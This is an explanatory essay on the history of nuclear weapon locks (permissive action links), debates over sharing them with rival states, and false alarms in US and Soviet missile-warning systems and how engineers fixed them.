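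John D. Stevenson, an Air Force general who commanded tactical forces, liked the locks from the start. By Agnew's account, he saw that without locks he had to keep his weapons under guard in a few places, but with them he could spread the weapons out without worrying that somebody would use one without authorization. Dispersed weapons are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so locks meant to prevent any misuse also made it more likely that some weapons would survive to be used when ordered. Stevenson's argument eventually helped persuade other officers. It also implied that a military with locks would keep more weapons in more places, which matters when deciding whether to share the locks with a rival.

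### From combination locks to weapons that disable themselves

The earliest locks were mechanical and had three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half of the combination. The first coded switches, Category A, went on missiles. A crew unlocked them by plugging in a portable box and entering a number. Category B switches, for bombs, needed fewer wires, which made it possible to unlock the weapon from some cockpits. Custodians could also check the code, change it, or lock the weapon again.

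Later designs dealt with guessing. A six-digit code has a million possible values. Suppose the lock shuts down after five wrong attempts (the real limits are not public). Somebody guessing at random then has a chance of

5/1,000,000 = 1/200,000.

The same five guesses would have about a 1 in 200 billion chance of unlocking the later Category F, which used twelve digits. Category D, which preceded F, could accept several different codes. A headquarters could unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked, and crews could practise with a training code that produced a realistic response but unlocked nothing. Other codes disabled the weapon.

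A long code does not protect a weapon if an intruder can bypass the lock. In 1961 the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would make itself unusable if anyone tampered with the lock, a feature Wiesner recommended the following year. The idea was sensitive even inside the weapons programme. Stevens, then a newly promoted supervisor at Sandia, was assigned to tone down Livermore's section of a joint report on safety. Livermore's Marvin Gustavson told him that the laboratory would withdraw its endorsement if he toned it down any further. One mild recommendation to investigate "more tamper-resistant" weapons remained in the report.

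Livermore's approach worked. The government transferred the project to Sandia in 1963, and by mid-1965 Sandia had finished its advanced designs and shelved them because no weapon programme wanted them yet. Category D and F locks later used the principle. If an intruder tampers with a weapon that has one of these locks, or enters too many wrong codes, the weapon has to go back to the factory before it can be used.

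What the unlocking code does inside the warhead is secret. Outside experts infer that the newer locks rely on cryptography, and some have guessed that the code supplies information the weapon needs in order to fire. There are also hints of a mechanical part, and no official account settles how the locks work. Their strength is also hard to judge. In 1987 Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off one of the best-protected weapons without the code. Agnew was less confident. He said in 2005 that people with physical access and enough time could get past any such device, however clever, but that it prevented someone from grabbing a weapon and using it immediately. On his view a lock gives the owner time to recover the weapon, which is still valuable.

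### Turkey in 1962 and again in 1974

The first serious test of the locks came too early, in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when some weapons in Europe had them but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. Turkish forces controlled the Jupiters, while Americans controlled the warheads. Kennedy was worried enough to have the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's explicit permission. Unlike a lock, that order depended on one officer carrying it out during a crisis.

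The 1974 case is more embarrassing, because by then there had been plenty of time. That summer Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus. Both belonged to NATO and both had American nuclear weapons on their territory. The American defence secretary discovered that many of the short-range weapons still had no permissive action links, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. (The published account speaks only of an armed quarrel between two NATO members, but it is hard to see which others it could mean.)

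The locks were meant for almost exactly this situation, which arose ten years after the date by which Wiesner had expected engineers to finish installing them. No local commander got a weapon, but for the unlocked weapons, the credit belongs to the American custodians and to whatever restraint the two governments showed. The Pentagon took another two years to complete the installation, and even then "complete" was an overstatement, because in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, including some of the kind Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

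The generals were not to blame for all of this. Each refit cost money, took the weapon out of service and required training for its custodians. A new bomb with a better lock was always a few years away, which served as an excuse to wait. The same excuse delayed the refits for detonation safety. Still, the engineers had built the equipment, the president had ordered it, and the cost was small, but no one had both the power and the patience to check that the weapons actually had locks.

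### The eight zeros

In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision about locks for the Minuteman missiles in American silos until a feasibility report was ready. The best-known story about these missiles concerns a different barrier, in the underground launch centre rather than in the warhead. The crew had to "enable" a missile from a panel before it would accept a launch command.

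Bruce Blair had worked at one of those panels. According to a National Park Service biography, he was an Air Force launch officer in the early 1970s, responsible for ten Minuteman missiles and, as a backup, for forty more. He later became a researcher at Princeton and campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. Blair said that until 1977 the panel had to show 00000000 and that every crew knew it. When the press took up the story, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon answered that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

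Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the version in force in 1973, the panel's eight dials would normally stand at zero. Its launch checklist included turning a switch, but a step for dialling in a number first appeared in the revised checklist of March 1978. Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on alert duty more often, so the command proposed letting one of the two officers sleep during a shift. This would break the two-person rule, so the command removed the enabling code from the launch centres and installed new panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

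The code may not have been all zeros. The manual also says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, with the equipment supplying some other code. In that case the denial could be literally true. But Blair was still right that the code was no safeguard, because whatever its digits were, it was already in the room, and a crew could enable its missiles without hearing from anyone.

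Until 1977, protection against an unauthorized Minuteman launch came mostly from the two-person rule and the rest of the launch procedure. Blair says crews had been napping on duty all along, in violation of that rule, and the Air Force tolerated it. The lock was introduced only because of a plan to cut staff costs.

### Navies, and the British exception

The US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles for even longer, with better reason. Nobody was likely to board a submerged submarine and seize its weapons, and no foreign troops had custody of them. Locks could also have prevented a submarine from retaliating, since submarines have trouble receiving messages and an attack might have destroyed the headquarters holding the codes. The Navy relied instead on several keys, announcements over the loudspeakers, and a launch routine that needed most of the crew. It did lock some weapons,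 such as nuclear depth charges, when it brought them ashore, where theft was more likely. It eventually added a coded control to the submarines too.

Britain went further and relied on procedure for all its own weapons. In 1966 the government's scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended permissive action links. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, had been armed with a key much like a bicycle lock key.

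British forces have never made an unauthorized launch, and neither have the American forces that had no locks. This is weak evidence that disciplined crews and careful drills can prevent one, because such a launch would be very rare in any case. Relying on procedure also suits some countries better than others. Britain has had a stable government and an obedient officer corps throughout the nuclear age. France, however, faced a generals' revolt against President de Gaulle, during which the government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device in Algeria so that the rebels could not get it.

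Locks prevent unauthorized use only until headquarters releases the codes, which limits their value in war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an essay on limited nuclear strikes, argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes anything, but that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike. By then commanders need flexibility, while a government trying to end the war needs tight control. The essay concludes that no command system can provide both, so the United States should rely less on limited nuclear options.

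### Helping a rival lock its weapons

An unauthorized nuclear explosion in one country could start a war that kills people in another, so states have a selfish reason to help their enemies lock up their weapons. Agnew told *The New York Times* in 2007 that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," with India, Pakistan, China and even Iran in mind. The United States has shared safety and security technology with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but has refused key techniques to China and Pakistan.

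*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) tries to explain the difference, using archives and interviews with people who took part. Most earlier explanations concern the motives of the state that would be giving the help. It may fear that sharing looks like approval of the other state's bomb and encourages more states to build one, or that voters and rivals will punish it for helping an adversary. Ding thinks these motives are real, but that the earlier explanations leave out the engineering, which makes some devices much harder to share than others, even between governments that want to.

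Ding's argument depends on tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by working with someone who has it and can't easily write down. Sharing a simple lock takes very little of it. Once a foreign engineer knows that a coded switch can sit in the arming circuit, and roughly why, he can design his own. A complex lock is closely tied to the particular warhead it protects. To help with one, American scientists would have to discuss how the other side's warhead works without learning, or giving away, more than either government allows. Ding argues that they can do this only if the two sides' scientists already have a strong working relationship, because they need to trust each other and know which questions are safe. On this theory, states can share basic devices even with little contact, but will share complex ones only where technical cooperation is robust.

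The United States helped the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, a period that included the Cuban missile crisis and the construction of the Berlin Wall. The help covered environmental sensors and permissive action links, which were then simple electromechanical locks. Ding classes this technology as basic, and sharing it did not require joint laboratories or long visits. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan that Moscow could read.

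China is the opposite case. Its political relations with the United States between 1990 and 1999 were far better than Soviet–American relations had been in 1962, yet the United States withheld the technology, which had become complex. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces scientific cooperation back to the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer eager to learn. But the two countries' weapons laboratories only began exchanges in the mid-1990s, and accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs ended them within a few years. Agnew thought the alarm was nonsense, since China already had megaton weapons, but it meant that American weapon scientists could hardly discuss the insides of warheads with Chinese colleagues.

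Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Ding examines the question of American help up to 2003. The United States again held back the complex devices. The two countries' weapon scientists had almost no relationship, and each side distrusted the other. A Pakistani general offered an American lock would have to wonder whether it also let the United States disable the weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids helping other states to make nuclear weapons and does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear power, so lawyers could argue about whether providing a better lock counted as forbidden help.

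The United States did share complex technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007. American and Russian weapon scientists had started visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, and a formal agreement on exchanging warhead safety and security information followed in December 1994. The scientists had years to find out whom they could trust and what they could talk about.

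The comparison between the Soviet Union and China is the most persuasive part of the study. If hostility prevented sharing, the Soviet Union should have got nothing in 1962 and China should have done better in the 1990s. The Russian case is less clear because motives alone would predict sharing there, just as they would predict refusal for Pakistan. Russia was no longer an enemy, Washington was frightened about the security of Russian weapons, and sharing couldn't encourage a country that already had thousands of warheads to go nuclear. Technical trust also depends on politics, as the end of the Chinese exchanges showed. Four cases can't separate these causes. Ding does establish that willingness isn't enough, and that a government that may one day want to share a complex safeguard has to start the scientific contacts well in advance. He extends the lesson to other emerging technologies,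 and there have been calls for a permissive action link for AI.

By that standard, the United States and China are not well prepared. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how a Stanford group worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two governments also opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that helped run an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings keep some people acquainted, but they fall far short of talks between weapon designers about locks.

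### Would locks make a new nuclear state bolder?

Feaver raises a different objection, which applies even if sharing locks is easy. A new nuclear state that doesn't trust its own officers will probably keep its warheads in storage, perhaps in pieces and away from the missiles. This is clumsy, but it keeps anyone from firing one quickly by mistake. If that state gets good locks, its leaders may feel able to assemble the weapons, put them on missiles and send them out to field units. The arsenal could then be more dangerous in a crisis, even though each weapon would be better protected.

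American history supports this objection. General Stevenson liked the locks because they would let him disperse his weapons, and there is no reason to think that a Pakistani or Chinese general would overlook the same advantage.

At a conference, Agnew asked a Pakistani brigadier how his country controlled its nuclear weapons, and the brigadier assured him that it kept the warheads separate from the missiles. This alarmed Agnew, because a man with a pickup truck could drive away with a separate warhead. He would have preferred it bolted to a missile, which couldn't reach the United States anyway. Storing warheads separately guards against a hasty launch but does much less to prevent theft by insiders, which was his main fear for Pakistan. The arrangement also may not last through a crisis. A government that expects an attack on its storage sites has a strong reason to move the warheads out,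 and they will be unlocked if it has refused locks or been refused them.

Whether sharing locks is wise depends on what the other state would do without help. The United States had already spread its weapons across Europe when Kennedy ordered the locks, so adding them had almost no downside. The Soviet Union was going to deploy a large arsenal whatever Washington told it. Feaver's objection is much stronger for a small arsenal that is still in storage, as Pakistan's was when the brigadier spoke to Agnew. In that case, offering locks would be safest alongside an agreement to keep the warheads in storage, although it is hard to see how an outsider could verify this.

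## False alarms in missile-warning systems and how they were fixed

A false alarm is a warning system's report of an attack that isn't happening. Locks can't stop a valid launch order that a president gives because of one. The American and Soviet systems have each produced several false alarms. Engineers usually found and fixed the cause, but the next alarm tended to have a different one.

### From a sensor to a command post

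An American warning starts with satellites that detect the infrared glow of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Radars then look for the missile. The coastal PAVE PAWS radars pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, picks up land-based missiles several minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, use these data to work out what is flying and where it will land.

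In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how NORAD then sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and PAVE PAWS also sent data directly to all four posts, so duty officers could compare the raw detections with NORAD's analysis. They couldn't do this with BMEWS, whose data went only to NORAD.

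The satellites compare each heat source with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. A system sensitive enough to catch every launch therefore produces many harmless detections. Officers evaluate these in a series of conference calls, with higher levels for more serious detections. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" and 78 conferences about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 of the routine conferences and 69 of the more serious ones.

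If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, officers convene a threat assessment conference. This brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. Officers convened four such conferences in the same eighteen months. The last step, a missile attack conference, would include the president, and by October 1980 nobody had convened one.

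### The Moon over Greenland

The BMEWS site at Thule, Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960 and falsely reported a missile attack four days later. It searched the sky with two fan-shaped radar beams, one above the other, and its computer could calculate the path of a missile that climbed through both. According to the official Air Force history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the rising Moon entered the lower beam and triggered the highest alarm level at NORAD. The Moon took another 20 minutes to reach the upper beam.

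A radar measures distance by timing echoes. The Thule search radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, so an echo from a missile would return within about 0.03 seconds. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. If the equipment matches an old echo to a recent pulse, a very distant object appears nearby.

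Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. Time described a "frantic flap", with bombers waiting on runways, until an engineer named Holmes heard the signals described over the telephone and recognised that they came from the Moon.

The fix relied on the long delay before radar echoes returned from the Moon. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician at Thule, describes a device called the Moon Gater, which staff switched on when they expected the Moon to rise in a radar's sector. It changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half so that the receiver would not pick up the Moon's late echoes. While the device was on, the receivers ran slightly out of tune, and status lights in the control room routinely turned yellow.

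The repair worked for the Moon, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference, as did signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. Engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles and confined the generators to shielded rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at both Thule and the Alaskan site until engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

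### Test data on a live display

In the late 1970s, NORAD tested new software on the 427M system, the same computers that processed live warnings. On 9 November 1979, engineers were running a simulation of a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the real warning displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard.

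The software behind the false alarm was there for a legitimate test, and its output somehow crossed to the live displays. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, says newspapers distorted the event when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure "could not be replicated", and wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

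NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on live computers and asked for a separate system, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million to build an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs. Its computers could do the same work as the live system but had no physical or electrical connection to it. Officials approved the requirement and the purchase in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18 months. The facility began operating in September 1980.

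Running simulations on a disconnected computer was a particularly good repair because it kept simulated data out of the live system without anyone having to know how the data had got there before. The facility for doing this came too late for the false alarms of June 1980, and NORAD spent part of that week trying to reproduce a fault on the live system.

### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the reserve centre's display showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared before anyone put forces on alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

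Six days later the false numbers returned and lasted longer. The times below are in US Eastern time and come mainly from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper. Most of the missile counts come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter that week.

| Time (a.m.) | What the displays showed | What officers did |
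|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | Pentagon: missiles marked as non-threatening, for a few seconds | Took no action |
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | Strategic Air Command: display cleared | NORAD reported no detections; crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard |
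| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon: shortly afterwards, 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference |
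| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD gave its formal answer that there was no attack |
| 2:57 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 2:58 | | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

Officers soon doubted the numbers, for three reasons that Hart and Goldwater collected in interviews. The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts didn't change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different counts. (An attack in which 220 missiles have already landed should also be noticeable without a display.)

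The duty officer moved to a more serious conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false, which is harder to understand. According to the senators, he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the more serious conference also triggered precautions automatically, so an airborne command post took off even though nobody believed the warning.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

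NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Investigators concluded that a failing 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, the small computer that prepared the messages, was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so the staff there saw nothing wrong and could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

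In common binary codes a 0 and a 2 differ by one bit, so a single bad output could turn one into the other. This fits counts such as 2, 200, 220 and 2,020, but not the count of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 that appeared on a Pentagon display on 6 June. Several laboratories examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The chip is still the best explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete.

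The first repair was a software change meant to recognise the error and interrupt the false messages. NORAD also returned the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software did not stop the false messages.

Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the reserve centre's 2,020. Two minutes later, bomber crews were again starting their engines while the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD answered about a minute and a half later, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes, according to Brown. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980),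 written that day, confirms that officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference.

The second round of repairs was much more thorough. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command posts opened permanent voice lines to identify false displays quickly. Engineers then changed the line-check message to an ordinary communications test with no field for a missile count. They also gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out.

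They also added a stronger error check, called a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by an agreed number and sends the remainder along with the message. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. In a simplified decimal version with 7 as the divisor, 000 has a remainder of 0 and 200 has a remainder of 4, so the receiver could tell if 000 had changed to 200 on the way. The sender must calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part, because a remainder calculated afterwards would match the corrupted message and the receiver would not detect the error.

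The new message format was probably the most valuable of these changes, because a line-check message with no field for a missile count can't easily turn into an attack warning, even if error checking misses a fault.

Strategic Air Command also changed its procedures. Its duty officer previously had to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, he normally had to wait until NORAD had enough confidence in the warning or the direct sensor data showed missiles. Brown also worried that officers who saw too many false alarms would ignore a real warning.

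### What the auditors found

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had been criticising NORAD's computers since 1978. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of its testimony, reports that the Air Force accepted the deficient 427M system in September 1979 despite these warnings. The simulated attack appeared on the live displays two months later.

GAO's main report on the alarms, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), judged that the test facility should prevent another alarm like November's, and that the new messages and checks should prevent another like June's. But it found that the warning computers still had no uninterruptible power supply, so if commercial power failed, they could be without power for five or six minutes until the backup came on. It also criticized NORAD's plan to keep its inadequate computers until the late 1980s.

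Senators Hart and Goldwater blamed the poor equipment on federal purchasing rules, which treated missile-warning computers much like payroll computers. GAO's auditors disagreed. They found that buying the 427M system had taken a normal 34 months, but installing it and getting it to work was taking another 121 months, compared with a typical 30. The Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to process data in real time, and four contract offices, only one of them at NORAD, were managing eight contractors. GAO has the better argument, since the delay came almost entirely after the purchase.

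Four years later, the head of GAO, Charles Bowsher, updated Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985). He reported that the uninterruptible power supply was nearly finished and that NORAD had installed bypass systems so that a breakdown in the communications computers would no longer stop everything. NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but "false events have not stopped".

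NORAD and the other command posts also processed data differently, so they could reach different conclusions from the same information. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained in 1985. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987, but later changed the date to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reported that by July 1989 the Air Force had worked on five modernisation programmes for almost eight years without putting any phase into operation. It expected to need at least $535 million more and another five years. The government was much slower to replace the system than engineers had been to repair its specific faults, which took them months.

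### Sunlight on Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled American missile launches to a bunker south of Moscow commanded by Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Tensions were high because the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe in response to Soviet ones (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The system eventually showed five launches. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

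The Soviet designers had tried to avoid this kind of error. American satellites look down at the whole Earth, where bright clouds and snow can resemble missile exhaust. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet satellites looked at the Earth's edge instead, so that a missile would show up against black space after rising five or ten miles. Sunlight reflected from clouds passes through a lot of atmosphere at that angle and is usually too faint to matter by the time it reaches the satellite. But on that night, close to the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the software classified the bright spots as missiles.

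*Nuclear Near Miss*, an article on Johnson's Russia List, reports that investigators traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382 and that programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. Few other details of the repair are public. The Soviet Union later also put warning satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator. This gave operators a second view from a different angle, and a reflection that dazzles one satellite is unlikely to dazzle the other at the same time.

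### Real rockets that looked like attacks

Some false alarms occur when a working sensor detects a real object that is mistaken for a missile. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to tell him that a radar had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

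In March 1980 a Soviet submarine near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles in a training exercise. Early in a missile's flight, the computers can only calculate a range of places where it might land. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the range for one of these missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers convened a threat assessment conference. GAO considered the November and June alarms preventable but expected misreadings like the one in March to happen again, because nobody can design a system for every exception.

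The best-known case occurred in Russia on 25 January 1995, after Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow and other governments weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. They saw a multi-stage rocket rising quickly from an area where American submarines might operate, and their warning reached President Yeltsin. The alert ended within minutes, when it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

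The operators needed the information their own government already had, since a better radar would have detected the same rocket. Fixing this requires a reliable way to pass launch notices between countries and then to the operators. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging launch data, but it never opened.

### Why two kinds of sensor should agree

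American officers look for agreement between satellites and radars before they trust a warning, a principle they call dual phenomenology. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects a solid object, so a cloud that fools the first shouldn't fool the second. Suppose each type produces one convincing false alarm a year, at a random time, lasting ten minutes. The two alarms will overlap only if they start within ten minutes of each other. That leaves a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes, so the chance is

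20/525,600 ≈ 1/26,000.

This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but some past ones would violate that assumption. In 1979 and 1980 the false data entered the system after the sensors, so more satellites and radars would not have helped an officer who looked only at the combined display. Comparing sensors helped in June 1980 because officers could also see the direct readings, which showed no missiles. Requiring sensors to agree also does not prevent officers from mistaking a harmless rocket for an attack, because the rocket does give off heat and reflect radar.

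Requiring two types of sensor to agree also makes a warning system miss more attacks and take longer to confirm real ones. If each type detects 99% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both will detect only about 98%. Radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, so the empty Soviet radar screens in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm were only weak evidence that there was no attack.

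The rule is useful only to a country with both kinds of sensor working. According to the Nautilus Institute, Russia lost several radar sites when the Soviet Union broke up, and many of its satellites were by then near the end of their lives. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the remaining system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect a single launch. Russia's last old satellites stopped working in 2014, leaving it with only radars for more than a year. It launched six satellites of a new type between 2015 and 2022 and has built new radars, although Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar sites in May 2024.

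China developed its missile-warning systems later. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had infrared warning satellites in orbit and large radars that could probably confirm what the satellites detected. Very little is public about any false alarms these systems have produced.

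## From a warning to a launch decision

Engineers can measure how often a warning system gives false alarms, but the risk of a mistaken launch also depends on what leaders already believe, how long they have to decide, and what their procedures allow. Even a nearly perfect system can cause a mistaken launch if the government fires as soon as it gets an alarm. Waiting for a warhead to land before firing removes that risk, even if false alarms are frequent.

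### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults sent out false data two or three times a year. Suppose, then, that a system gives two convincing false alarms a year, or about 0.0055 a day, and never misses a real attack. In ordinary times, let the chance of an attack on any given day be one in a million. Bayes' rule, which *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies to American warning sensors, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

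0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0055) ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be wrong about once in 5,500 times. Now suppose there is a crisis, and the daily chance of attack is 1%. The sensors and their faults are the same as before, but the result is very different:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0055) ≈ 65%.

If engineers then cut false alarms tenfold, to one every five years, the figure rises to about 95%. False alarms become rare, but a leader who gets one in a crisis has much more reason to believe it.

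The repair is usually still worth making. The risk is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the leader fires because of it, so the repair lowers the risk unless it makes the leader more than ten times as likely to fire on a false alarm. That could happen with a leader who fires only when at least 90% sure, who would never have fired on the old system's alarms but would fire on every one of the new system's.

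American procedures may have made this problem worse. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about how likely an attack was, and positive reports from any two justified high confidence in an attack warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single faulty sensor could lead NORAD to report a false alarm with high confidence.

Officers could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The aviation industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Officers who have only ever seen false alarms could easily learn to treat warnings of an attack the same way.

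### Sagan's argument

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan argues that good organisation cannot make a large nuclear arsenal completely safe from accidents. He restates the argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, who argues new nuclear states will look after their weapons because they have strong incentives to do so.

Sagan starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily understand, and tight coupling means that events follow each other so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Sagan thinks nuclear command has both. A large arsenal is unavoidably complex, and governments couple it tightly on purpose so that they can retaliate promptly.

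Engineers usually protect such systems with redundancy, but backups add parts and therefore interactions. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling over the Thule radar station so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. NORAD already had blast sensors there for this purpose, but Strategic Air Command wanted its own source. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed and one of them had exploded, the evidence would have looked just like a Soviet attack on the station. A B-52 did crash near Thule in 1968, though without a nuclear explosion.

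Backups can also hide faults, because a system may go on working after one part has failed. Two parts may also share the same defect. Downer's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down when it received a number too large for it to handle, and control passed to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason. The part that manages the backups often has no backup of its own. The faulty multiplexer of 1980 was in a similar position, since NORAD's analysis passed through it on the way to the other command posts.

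People may also take more risks when they think a backup will save them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which managers launched in cold weather partly because its joints had a second rubber seal. The failure of the first seal made the second fail too. Sagan applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites, where additional guards might share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or make managers overconfident. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects.

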